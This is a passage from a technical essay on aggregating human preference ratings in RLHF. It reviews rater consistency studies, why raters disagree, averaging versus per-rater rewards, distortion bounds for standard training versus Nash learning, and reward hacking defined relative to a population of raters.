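The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 percent may combine these two counts, which would fit a dataset of 150 prompts. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips about 11 percent of verdicts. The simulation also didn't test a random half of the raters, which might have flipped some close verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether filtering would improve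 a reward model.

### How often people reverse their own choices

A more direct test is to ask people the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this with choices about who should receive a donated kidney. In the larger of its two studies, participants chose between two fictional patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

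Three of the repeated pairs were easy, with more than 99 percent of all choices going to the same patient. The 52 participants in the analysis went against their own usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on these pairs, compared with 12 to 14 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used kidney data from the same research group and found that people departed from their usual choice in 6.9 percent of repeated comparisons. No model of an individual's preferences could therefore predict more than 93.1 percent of these choices. A model with a squared term for each feature predicted 92.5 percent, which left at most 0.6 percentage points for a better model to gain.

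Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the reversals. On one controversial pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds on choices that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the rest. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and found that people were less consistent when the model gave the two patients similar scores. We would expect this from people who have stable preferences and find some decisions close. Inconsistency on one question is therefore weak evidence that a rater has no preferences in general, although it suggests that she has little at stake in that question.

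The controversial pairs are also a good test of the single-reward view. On one of them, 53 percent of all choices went to the first patient and 47 percent to the second. If all participants had shared one view and differed only through random error, each would have chosen the first patient about 53 percent of the time. Each person's more common choice would then have made up only around 60 percent of their answers, but it made up 86 percent. Most participants consistently favored one patient, but they disagreed about which one.

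The difference looks smaller across the full range of possible patients. Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time, while models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. But models of a simulated participant who followed fixed rules without error agreed only 88.6 percent of the time between sessions, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency came from fitting models to so few choices. The models of different people also had an advantage because they used data from all the sessions.

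People may well be less consistent when rating chatbot responses than these participants were when choosing between patients. The two tasks are quite different, and the participants saw a handful of clearly labeled features instead of paragraphs of text.

### What raters of chatbots disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements about chatbot responses using the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Previously, only the combined ratings had been available. Each dataset has at least 10,000 pairs of responses, and three to five people rated each pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

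The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
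| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues found that ambiguous prompts or matters of style, such as length and complexity, contributed to over 75 percent of disagreements. Even the last category includes more than raters' mistakes, since two people may both notice an error in a response but disagree about how much it matters.

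This is considerable evidence against treating disagreement as noise. A beginner and an expert can reasonably want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat without either making an error about a shared standard. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and they agreed with one another only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also didn't test whether each rater would make the same choice again, so a disagreement about length could reflect either stable preferences or inconsistent choices.

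Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models and measured their confidence on new pairs. A model trained on the majority's choice for each MultiPref pair gave its preferred response an average 79 percent chance of winning where raters had agreed, 80 percent where they had disagreed, and 82 percent where they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Majority labels leave out the dissenting votes, so that failure is easy to understand. Training on every individual vote lowered the model's confidence overall, but it was still almost as confident where raters had disagreed (66 percent) as where they had agreed (67 percent). This training should have helped more, because a pair that splits raters evenly should get nearly equal scores. In HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly higher where raters had agreed, at 72 percent compared with 68 percent. For a new pair, the model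 has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and it evidently learned little about how to do that. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a distribution of scores.

### Disagreeing about the best of several good answers

People can also prefer different responses while being content with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner.

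At least two of the three people accepted more than one response for 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides this. If only the most accepted response to each prompt is counted, the first response won 57 times and the third only 14. But a majority accepted the first response for 79 prompts and the third for 73, so the two were nearly equally acceptable.

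They illustrate the point with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. People forced to choose between these answers could disagree even if they all think both are fine.

The 79 percent figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses and doesn't show that their judgments followed distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if those acceptances had been scattered at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues' evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints is the written explanations that participants gave.

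When two responses win about equally often, a reward model gives them similar scores, and a policy trained with a KL penalty can keep producing both. Even if training did favor one of them, a rater who accepts either would lose very little. This kind of disagreement gives her a different true reward only in a technical sense, because a policy could hardly hack the pooled reward in a way that harms her.

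### Which disagreements could be true rewards

The single-reward view and the many-rewards view make different predictions about repeated questions. Suppose rater i chooses response A over response B with probability pᵢ each time she sees the pair. Then

(chance that two answers from the same rater match) − (chance that answers from two different raters match) = 2 · Var(pᵢ),

where both chances are averages over all raters. If everyone shares one reward and is equally prone to error, pᵢ is the same for everyone and the difference is zero. For the evenly split kidney question, two answers from the same person would match at least three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for different people.

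The evidence for separate rewards is strong when some raters reliably choose A and others reliably choose B. A positive difference alone isn't quite enough to show this, because a careful rater and a careless one who want the same thing will also have different values of pᵢ.

This test would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. An easy first step would be to count both the consistent and inconsistent repeated ratings already in PRISM.

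Asking a rater the same question again can't detect a mistake that she makes every time. If she prefers an answer because she believes something false, developers could give her the correct information and ask again. If she changes her mind, her first choice was an error by her own standards. If two raters read "helpful" differently, developers could specify what they mean by it and check whether the raters still disagree. Rewording the prompt and swapping the order of the responses would test whether a preference depends on how the question is presented.

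A rater's judgments are a reasonable candidate for a true reward if they pass these checks and conflict with other raters' equally stable judgments. The low-income student who wants to hear about the Pell Grant would very likely pass, since her reason doesn't depend on her mood or the wording of the question. Someone who gives the same greeting 10 points and then 100 would fail on that item but might still have firm views about medical advice. The checks therefore have to apply to particular kinds of judgment, because a developer who removes inconsistent raters altogether could lose some genuine preferences along with the noise.

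## The average over raters as the true reward

Some raters will pass all of these checks and still want opposite things. Even then, we can keep a single true reward by averaging the raters' own rewards. On this view, nobody has made a mistake, and a policy is good to the extent that raters' average utility under it is high. Reward hacking then means that training raises the pooled reward while average utility falls below its level under the reference policy.

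By this standard, the college-admissions chatbot hacks its pooled reward when it stops mentioning the Pell Grant. But a conflict between raters' interests isn't enough to count as hacking, because a policy change that lowers one rater's reward by 1 and raises another's by 2 improves the average.

### Why the average

One argument comes from economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank lotteries, such as a 30 percent chance of one outcome and a 70 percent chance of another. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, the theorem has three main conditions:

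- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, under which people act as if they were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms and treat everyone alike.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Only ranking by the sum of individual utilities meets these conditions. For a fixed population, this is the same as ranking by the average. The indifference condition means that social utility can depend only on individual utilities. Social and individual utilities are all expected values, so they are linear in the probabilities, and only a weighted sum preserves that property. Equal treatment then makes the weights equal.

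Not everyone accepts that society should rank lotteries this way. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney. Many people think it is fairer to toss a coin than to give the kidney to one patient outright, but the sum of expected utilities is the same either way.

Even if Harsanyi's theorem justifies averaging some measure of utility, it may not justify averaging the rewards that a reward model estimates. Harsanyi's utilities describe which risks a person would take to get an outcome, while a Bradley–Terry reward describes how reliably she picks one response over another. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities concern definite outcomes, not lotteries.

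Shirali and colleagues argue that because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, adding a different constant to each rater's rewards doesn't change anyone's choices. A sensible way of combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking whichever constants we pick, but many well-known rules don't.

Suppose rater 1 values response a at 5 and b at 1, while rater 2 values a at 2 and b at 3. A rule that maximizes the lowest reward selects a, because its lowest reward is 2 and b's is 1. If we add 10 to both of rater 1's rewards, the rule selects b, because the lowest rewards are now 3 for b and 2 for a. Nash welfare, which multiplies the raters' rewards, also switches from a (10 versus 3) to b (33 versus 30). The average favors a by 1.5 in both cases.

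Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, any rule that passes this test must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the raters' rewards plus a constant. If the ranking has to survive every choice of constants, they reason, then the change in the combined score between two responses can depend only on how much each rater's reward changes. Writing ψ for that dependence, they get

ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ),

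where r and Δ are lists with one entry per rater. The only continuous solutions of this equation are linear. (Strictly speaking, the combined score could also be an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, because that gives the same ranking.)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal ones because weighting people unequally would need a strong justification. The theorem also applies only to rules that score each response using only its own rewards. They point out that it doesn't cover the Borda count, because a response's count depends on the other responses. It also wouldn't cover a rule that used each rater's gain over the reference policy, because the subtraction cancels the unknown constant. The theorem is therefore a good argument against only some formulas for protecting the worst-off rater.

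### How far training can fall short

If average utility is the true reward, we can ask how much of it a training method might lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a concept from voting theory called distortion:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility / average utility achieved).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method gets only half of what was possible for some population of raters. The worst case also covers every reference policy and every limit on the KL divergence from it, and the best achievable policy must stay within the same limit. The amount of data is unlimited, so distortion measures the loss from information that comparisons don't contain, not from having too few comparisons.

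Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater prefers a to b with probability

σ(β · (u(a) − u(b))).

This β measures how closely raters' choices follow their utilities, and is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. A rater choosing between a response worth 1 and one worth 0 picks the better response 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and 99 percent if β is 4.60.

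Surprisingly, noisier choices make average utility easier to estimate. When β is small, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in a straight line with its advantage in utility, so a rater who cares twice as much moves the win rate about twice as far. When β is large, the curve flattens out, and a rater with a moderate preference chooses almost as consistently as one with a strong preference. We can measure how much the curve bends by dividing its slope at zero by its average slope between 0 and β:

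D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.34 when β is 4.60. For large β it is close to β/2. Gölz and colleagues compared standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons with every other policy. Their bounds, for large β, are:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit | With a KL limit and correlated pairs |
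|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (RLHF or direct preference optimization) | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β | No upper bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Without a KL limit, standard training selects the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is at most D(β)², or about 5.5 when β is 4.60. The proof loses a factor of D twice, first when comparing the winner with the average response in the data and then when comparing it with the best response. Gölz and colleagues also proved a lower bound of (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) shrinks to zero as β grows.

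A KL limit can make things much worse. To put numbers on their construction, suppose β is 10. Nearly all raters value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but 2 raters in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Suppose also that c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, so that a and b are almost always compared with c. Response a beats c about 2.2 times in 10,000, and b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000 because the rare raters who value b almost always choose it. The pooled fit therefore ranks b above a, even though average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b.

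This would do no harm if the policy could switch to c, which has the highest score. But if the reference policy almost never writes c, the KL limit rules that out and leaves a choice between a and b. Training picks b, which is worth about 1/500 as much as a.

The example works only if raters compared responses very unlike those the reference policy writes. Developers who use an openly released reward model, as *Rufus-Air*'s did, could face such a mismatch, though probably a less extreme one. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can still be exponential when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

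The last column of the table covers data in which the choice of one response affects which response appears beside it. On such data, the distortion of standard training has no upper bound, whatever the value of β. Gölz and colleagues worry that this problem could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

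All of these ratios depend on where zero is. If two responses have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, choosing the worse one gives a ratio of 2. Adding 0.5 to every utility would reduce the ratio to 1.17 without changing anybody's choices. The bounds are useful for comparing methods, but a distortion of 2 means raters are half as satisfied as they could be only if a utility of 0 has some independent meaning.

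### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β) if each rater provides only one comparison. Their proof uses a population in which a few raters strongly prefer one response and everyone else mildly prefers the alternatives.

Suppose, for example, that β is 4.60 and that 2.3 percent of raters value the special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7 percent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every response then wins half of its comparisons with every other. The special response has an average utility of about 0.023, which is 2.34 times the others' average of 0.0098. But the data look the same whichever response is the special one, so a method can only pick at random, and with many responses it will almost always pick the wrong one.

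If raters provide two or more comparisons each, a method could look for the few people who keep choosing the same response. The bound still applies to any method that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability when it loses to every other response by a majority. Standard training and Nash learning are both such methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the basic problem arises even with two responses. Unless the chance of choosing a response is linear in its utility advantage, two populations can produce the same win rates but have different average utilities.

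### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, without scoring either response individually. The model can learn each pair's win rate separately, so the win rates don't have to fit a single ranking. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears.

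The method then treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and its payoff is the probability that its response wins. The goal is the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′),

which does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

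In an example from Munos and colleagues, there are three responses and three types of rater. Each type has a preference about only one pair of responses and chooses at random on the other two pairs. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Standard training without a KL penalty always gives the first response if type 1 makes up 30 percent of raters and the others 35 percent each, but always gives the second if type 1 makes up 36 percent and the others 32 percent each. The Nash policy changes only slightly, with the probabilities of the first, second and third responses going from 35, 35 and 30 percent to 32, 32 and 36 percent.

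Computing an exact equilibrium over all possible texts is impossible, so Munos and colleagues approach it gradually. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the current policy writes one response and a blend of the current and reference policies writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that the first response wins, and the next update uses this estimate as the reward, along with a KL penalty. In a summarization experiment, a larger language model acting as judge chose the best version of Nash-MD over an RLHF baseline 59.8 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison was not fair because the two methods used different learned models. Because the experiment used a single AI judge, it also couldn't test how well the method serves people who disagree.

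Gölz and colleagues' proof that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion is short. Let π_N be the Nash policy, π* now the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit, and U(π) the average utility of a policy. Since π_N wins at least half the time against π*,

0 ≤ P(π_N preferred to π*) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(π_N) − ℓ · U(π*)),

where L is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The second inequality holds because the curve lies between two straight lines with these slopes. Rearranging gives U(π*) / U(π_N) ≤ L/ℓ, which is D(β).

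This guarantee doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the college example, we can rescale the utilities so that high-income users get 0.1 from an answer without the grant and 0 from one with it, while low-income users get 0 without it and 1 with it. With β at 10, mentioning the grant wins 42 percent of comparisons, as before. Nash learning without a KL limit would produce a policy that never mentions it, for an average utility of 0.08. Always mentioning it would give 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5, well within the guarantee of 5. But the reference policy, which mentions the grant half the time, gives 0.14, so Nash learning has lowered average utility.

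Playing against the toughest opponent may also be too cautious. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether such a pessimistic objective suits generative models. Munos and colleagues suggest that dropping the scalar reward could help avoid reward hacking, but a policy can still learn to exploit errors in a preference model.

### The sign estimator

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies to methods that must work for any population of raters. A method can do better if raters' preferences have some helpful structure. Aouad and colleagues try to find the average reward assuming that these preferences are symmetric.

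For two responses a and b, let Δ be the average difference in utility and let δ be the amount by which a particular rater's difference departs from it. Symmetry means that δ is as likely to take any value as its negative. If raters follow a Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons that a wins is

g(Δ) = E[σ(Δ + δ)].

When Δ is zero, the raters who lean toward a balance those who lean toward b, so g(0) is 1/2. Since g increases with Δ, response a wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher than b's. The size of the majority doesn't measure the size of that difference.

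Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, but their proof requires the stronger condition that it holds for the difference between two responses. Suppose three equal groups of raters differ from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on response a and by 0, 1 and −1 on response b. These departures are symmetric for each response, but subtracting b's from a's gives −1, −1 and 2, which are not symmetric. If a and b have the same average utility, two-thirds of raters still prefer b.

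The sign estimator uses majorities by changing the loss function. The standard loss penalizes a reward model more the more confidently it predicts the wrong choice. The sign estimator counts every wrong prediction equally, so the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most choices. Under symmetry, the ranking by average utility agrees with the majority on every pair, so no ranking can do better. In the earlier example, standard training ranks the long technical answer second because raters find it hard to judge. The sign estimator would correctly rank it first, since a majority prefers it to each of the short answers.

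A loss that counts errors changes in jumps, which rules out ordinary gradient training. Aouad and colleagues replace each jump with a smooth curve that they steepen during training. If utilities are linear in a set of features, the method recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length. The direction is enough to train a policy, because changing the KL coefficient has the same effect as changing the length.

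They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", which are language-model personas based on real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona would be to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these probabilities, the researchers fitted a preference vector for each persona and took the average as the truth. They then simulated individual choices and compared the two estimators:

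| Estimator | Angle from the true average vector | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.24° | 11.60% |
| Sign estimator | 41.55° | 8.21% |

The researchers had not made the personas symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. When they increased the variance of the personas' preferences twelvefold, which made the typical differences about 3.5 times as large, standard training ranked 18.2 percent of pairs differently from the true average, and the sign estimator ranked 11.2 percent differently. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted users into groups and fitted a reward model to each group.

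But these are simulated people, and their preferences were fairly similar. Two randomly chosen personas differed by an average of 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer, and even standard training agreed with the average on 88 percent of pairs. The experiment provides evidence that the sign estimator is a modest improvement for populations like this one, but little evidence about populations where a minority has much more at stake.

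Symmetry fails badly in such populations. In the college example, the sign estimator would follow the majority and leave out the grant. If a developer wants the average so that a few people's strong needs count, the sign estimator is least reliable in the cases that matter most to her.

### Whose utilities count for how much

An average over raters has no clear meaning unless their utilities are on the same scale. If we multiply all of one rater's utilities by ten, her ranking of the responses stays the same, but her influence on the average grows tenfold. If she always chooses the response she prefers, we can't tell from her comparisons which scale is right.

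Gölz and colleagues avoid this by giving every rater the same β. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. A rater who chooses more consistently then counts as having a stronger preference, which is plausible if raters take equal care, but they may not. Suppose two raters would each gain 0.4 from the same response. One is tired and chooses it 73 percent of the time, while the other is alert and chooses it 98 percent of the time. With a shared β of 5, their choices imply gains of 0.2 and 0.8, so the alert rater has four times the influence.

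It can still make sense to compare people's utilities. Most of us would agree that learning about financial aid matters more to a student who can't otherwise afford college than skipping a paragraph about it matters to one who can. But that judgment relies on knowing something about the students' lives. A developer who takes the average as the true reward has to make such judgments, or let differences in the raters' consistency determine how much each rater's utilities count.

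### Raters who lose when the average rises

Even with a perfect common scale, the policy with the highest average can leave many raters worse off. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives every rater a utility of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1, so both average 2. If we raise the 3 to 3.1, the second response has the higher average. A policy that switches to it improves by this standard, even though half the raters lose 1 unit of utility.

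The users who lose can even be a large majority. If the college chatbot started mentioning the grant every time instead of half the time, average utility would rise by 0.6, but 80 percent of users would be worse off. Each of them would lose only 0.5, while each low-income user would gain 5, so many people would probably call this an improvement. The share of users worse off is a poor measure on its own because it doesn't reflect how much each person loses.

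Brodkey and colleagues found the same pattern with real ratings. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. Nash learning and another method that served everyone the same mix of coffees both raised average utility compared with an untrained, equal mix, but lowered it for several groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group in each run, the best fixed mix gave on average 1.28 times as much utility as Nash learning and 1.12 times as much as the untrained mix.

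The researchers deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so losses may be less common among groups in general. In a second study, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, Nash learning reduced the corresponding ratio from 1.74 to 1.36. Two of the six answers were wrong, and the untrained mix gave one of them a third of the time. Training on pooled preferences can help every group when some answers are bad for nearly everyone, but there is less opportunity for this on matters of taste.

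A defender of the average can accept that some raters lose. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the raters would maximize their expected utility by choosing the policy with the highest average. Losses may also even out, since a chatbot answers many prompts and a rater who loses on one can gain on another. This second argument works well if the losses fall on different people each time. But if the same students get worse answers about financial aid, housing and health care, their losses add up, and the average can still rise if other users gain more.

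## Each rater's reward as a true reward in its own right

A higher average reward hardly matters to a student who keeps getting worse answers about financial aid. Instead of averaging, we can give each rater her own true reward. With 1,000 raters, there are 1,000 true rewards, and training can raise the expected return under some while lowering it under others. We write R_i for rater i's reward and J_i(π) for her expected return under policy π.

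Treating each rater's reward as a true reward avoids the hardest problem with averaging the rewards, which is deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. But it requires a definition of reward hacking that works for many rewards at once.

### Hackability against a population

A natural extension of Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability calls a proxy unhackable against a population if it forms an unhackable pair with every rater's reward. Let Ĵ be the expected return under the proxy and J_i the expected return under rater i's reward. If Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) but J_i(π′) < J_i(π) for some rater i, the proxy and that rater's reward form a hackable pair. An unhackable proxy can therefore rank one policy strictly above another only if no rater strictly prefers the reverse. If two raters have opposite strict preferences between two policies, the proxy must give both policies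 the same score.

These forced ties can spread to pairs of policies that everyone ranks the same way. Suppose version A of the college-admissions chatbot never mentions the Pell Grant, version B always does, and version C is the same as A but with typos. High-income users like A best, then C, then B, because they would rather put up with typos than read about the grant. Low-income users like B best, then A, then C. The groups disagree about A versus B and about B versus C, so the proxy must tie both pairs. A and C are then tied as well, so the proxy can't penalize the typos even though everyone prefers A to C.

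Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that, when policies may randomize, a non-constant proxy can be unhackable against a rater with a non-constant reward only if it ranks all policies exactly as she does. A proxy can't match two different rankings, so if two such raters order even one pair of policies differently, only a constant proxy, which gives training nothing to optimize, is unhackable against both.

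Two raters can conflict in this way even if they rank all the responses in the same order. Suppose rater 1 values responses a, b and c at 1, 0.6 and 0, and rater 2 values them at 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives b is worth 0.6 to rater 1 and 0.4 to rater 2. A policy that gives a or c with equal probability is worth 0.5 to both. Rater 1 therefore prefers the first policy, and rater 2 prefers the second.

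If a proxy scores a at 1 and c at 0, any score it gives b will conflict with at least one rater. For example, if it scores b at 0.5, a policy that gives a 55 percent of the time and c otherwise scores higher than one that always gives b, but rater 1 prefers the policy that always gives b. The proxy would have to score b at 0.6 to never conflict with rater 1, and at 0.4 to never conflict with rater 2.

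*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the same result geometrically. Two returns conflict if, at some policy, a small change in some direction raises one and lowers the other, so only returns that always rise and fall together do not conflict.

Considering fewer policies doesn't help unless we cut the set down drastically. Skalse and colleagues proved that their theorem still holds if we keep only policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem requires only a small region in which the policy's probabilities can vary freely. Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy also leaves such a region, as long as the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

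The strict definition is therefore too demanding for a population of raters, because every useful proxy fails it as soon as two raters differ slightly. This means the definition can't separate harmful training from harmless training. Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax it for a single true reward. One is to ignore pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some amount ε. With many raters, this would sensibly excuse cases where people would accept either response, but ε has to mean the same thing for every rater, which again requires a common scale. The other is to count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which seems to require knowing how likely training is to reach each policy.

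### Comparing each rater with the reference policy

It is more practical to consider only two policies, the trained one and the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this for a single true reward, using people's comparisons to repair a faulty proxy. They prove, under strong assumptions that include error-free comparisons, that the repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only these two policies once the resulting policy stops changing.

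On such a small set, Skalse and colleagues' definition nearly coincides with Laidlaw and colleagues'. If training has raised the proxy return, the pair of rewards is hackable exactly when the true return has fallen below the reference policy's.

For a population, this gives a simple test. Rater i is worse off if

J_i(π) < J_i(π_ref),

and the share worse off is the fraction of raters for whom this holds. If we add a constant to a rater's reward or multiply it by ten, the answer stays the same, so the share worse off doesn't depend on a common scale as the average does. Since the share ignores the size of the losses, developers should report those as well.

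A rater can be worse off without being a victim of reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The Pell Grant question has only two possible answers, and a low-income student's reward has a correlation of −1 with the pooled reward. The pooled reward is therefore not a proxy for her reward on this question, and her loss doesn't count as reward hacking.

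Across everything she asks the chatbot, the correlation is probably positive, because she likes clear and correct answers as much as anyone. Her total return may also have risen, even though her return on prompts about financial aid has fallen. The share of people who are worse off therefore depends on which prompts we include, and a figure for all prompts can hide a group that loses badly on one topic.

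The share worse off also depends on the reference policy. If a trained policy never mentions the grant, nobody is worse off when the reference policy never mentioned it either, but every low-income user loses 10 when the reference policy always did. There is no particular reason to think the reference policy is fair, since it may simply imitate answers that a few contractors wrote. A low share worse off is therefore evidence that training did little harm, but much weaker evidence that the model serves people well.

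### How much correlation protects a rater

If we know how strongly a rater's reward correlates with the pooled reward, we can bound how much she could lose. Liu and colleagues proved this bound for a single unknown true reward in their work on robust training against correlated proxies, but we can apply it to one rater at a time.

Rescale the pooled reward so that, under the reference policy, it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and rescale rater i's reward to have a variance of 1 as well. Let r_i be the correlation between the two under the reference policy, and let g be the trained policy's average pooled reward, which is now also its gain over the reference policy. Then

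J_i(π) − J_i(π_ref) ≥ r_i · g − √(1 − r_i²) · √(χ² − g²).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is 1 less than the average, under the reference policy, of the squared ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The bound holds only if the trained policy never gives a response that the reference policy would never give.

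Suppose the proxy gain g is 0.5 and χ² is 0.34, so that the last square root is √(0.34 − 0.25) = 0.3. A rater with a correlation of 0.8 is certain to gain at least

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22.

For a rater with a correlation of 0.3, the result is

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.954 × 0.3 = −0.136,

so she could lose about 0.14 of a standard deviation. An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues is looser, giving a gain of at least 0.19 for the first rater and a possible loss of 0.19 for the second.

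The formula has a geometric explanation, in which the pooled reward, the rater's reward and the change in policy are three arrows. The cosine of the angle between the two rewards is r_i, and the cosine of the angle between the change in policy and the pooled reward is g/√χ². In the worst case, the rater's arrow and the policy's arrow lie on opposite sides of the pooled reward, so the angle between them is the sum of these two angles. The rater is safe if that sum is 90 degrees or less. In the example, the policy's angle is 31 degrees. The first rater's angle is 37 degrees, for a total of 68, and the second's is 73, for a total of 104.

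Solving for the correlation at which a rater is just safe gives

r_i ≥ √(1 − g²/χ²),

which is 0.51 here.

Since only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, we can set the average reward for every prompt to zero. Gentle training, with a strong KL penalty, then changes each response's probability roughly in proportion to its pooled reward. The policy's angle is close to zero, and each rater's gain is close to r_i · g, so a rater gains if their reward correlates positively with the pooled reward and loses if it correlates negatively.

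Harder training weakens the guarantee quickly. Suppose the pooled reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, and the trained policy gives only responses from the top 1 percent. Then g is about 2.67 and χ² is 99, so only raters with a correlation of at least 0.96 are guaranteed not to lose. A rater with a correlation of 0.8 could lose up to 3.6 standard deviations.

She almost certainly wouldn't lose that much, because the worst case assumes a reward function constructed to give low scores to whatever the policy does more often, as far as the correlation allows. If her reward and the pooled reward were jointly normal, she would gain 0.8 × 2.67, or about 2.1.

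Liu and colleagues recognize that optimizing against every correlated function can make a policy too cautious. One of their methods therefore considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time in the traffic simulator. This helped in their tests, but less when the evaluation rewards included features missing from training. They also had no principled way to choose the correlation, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result (a correlation of 0.4 in their language-model experiment).

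A developer with actual raters could replace Liu and colleagues' abstract set with an observed one. If each rater supplied enough comparisons, the developer could estimate that rater's reward and correlation instead of assuming them. The observed set would leave out reward functions that nobody has and include those of raters with negative correlations, which Liu and colleagues' set excludes.

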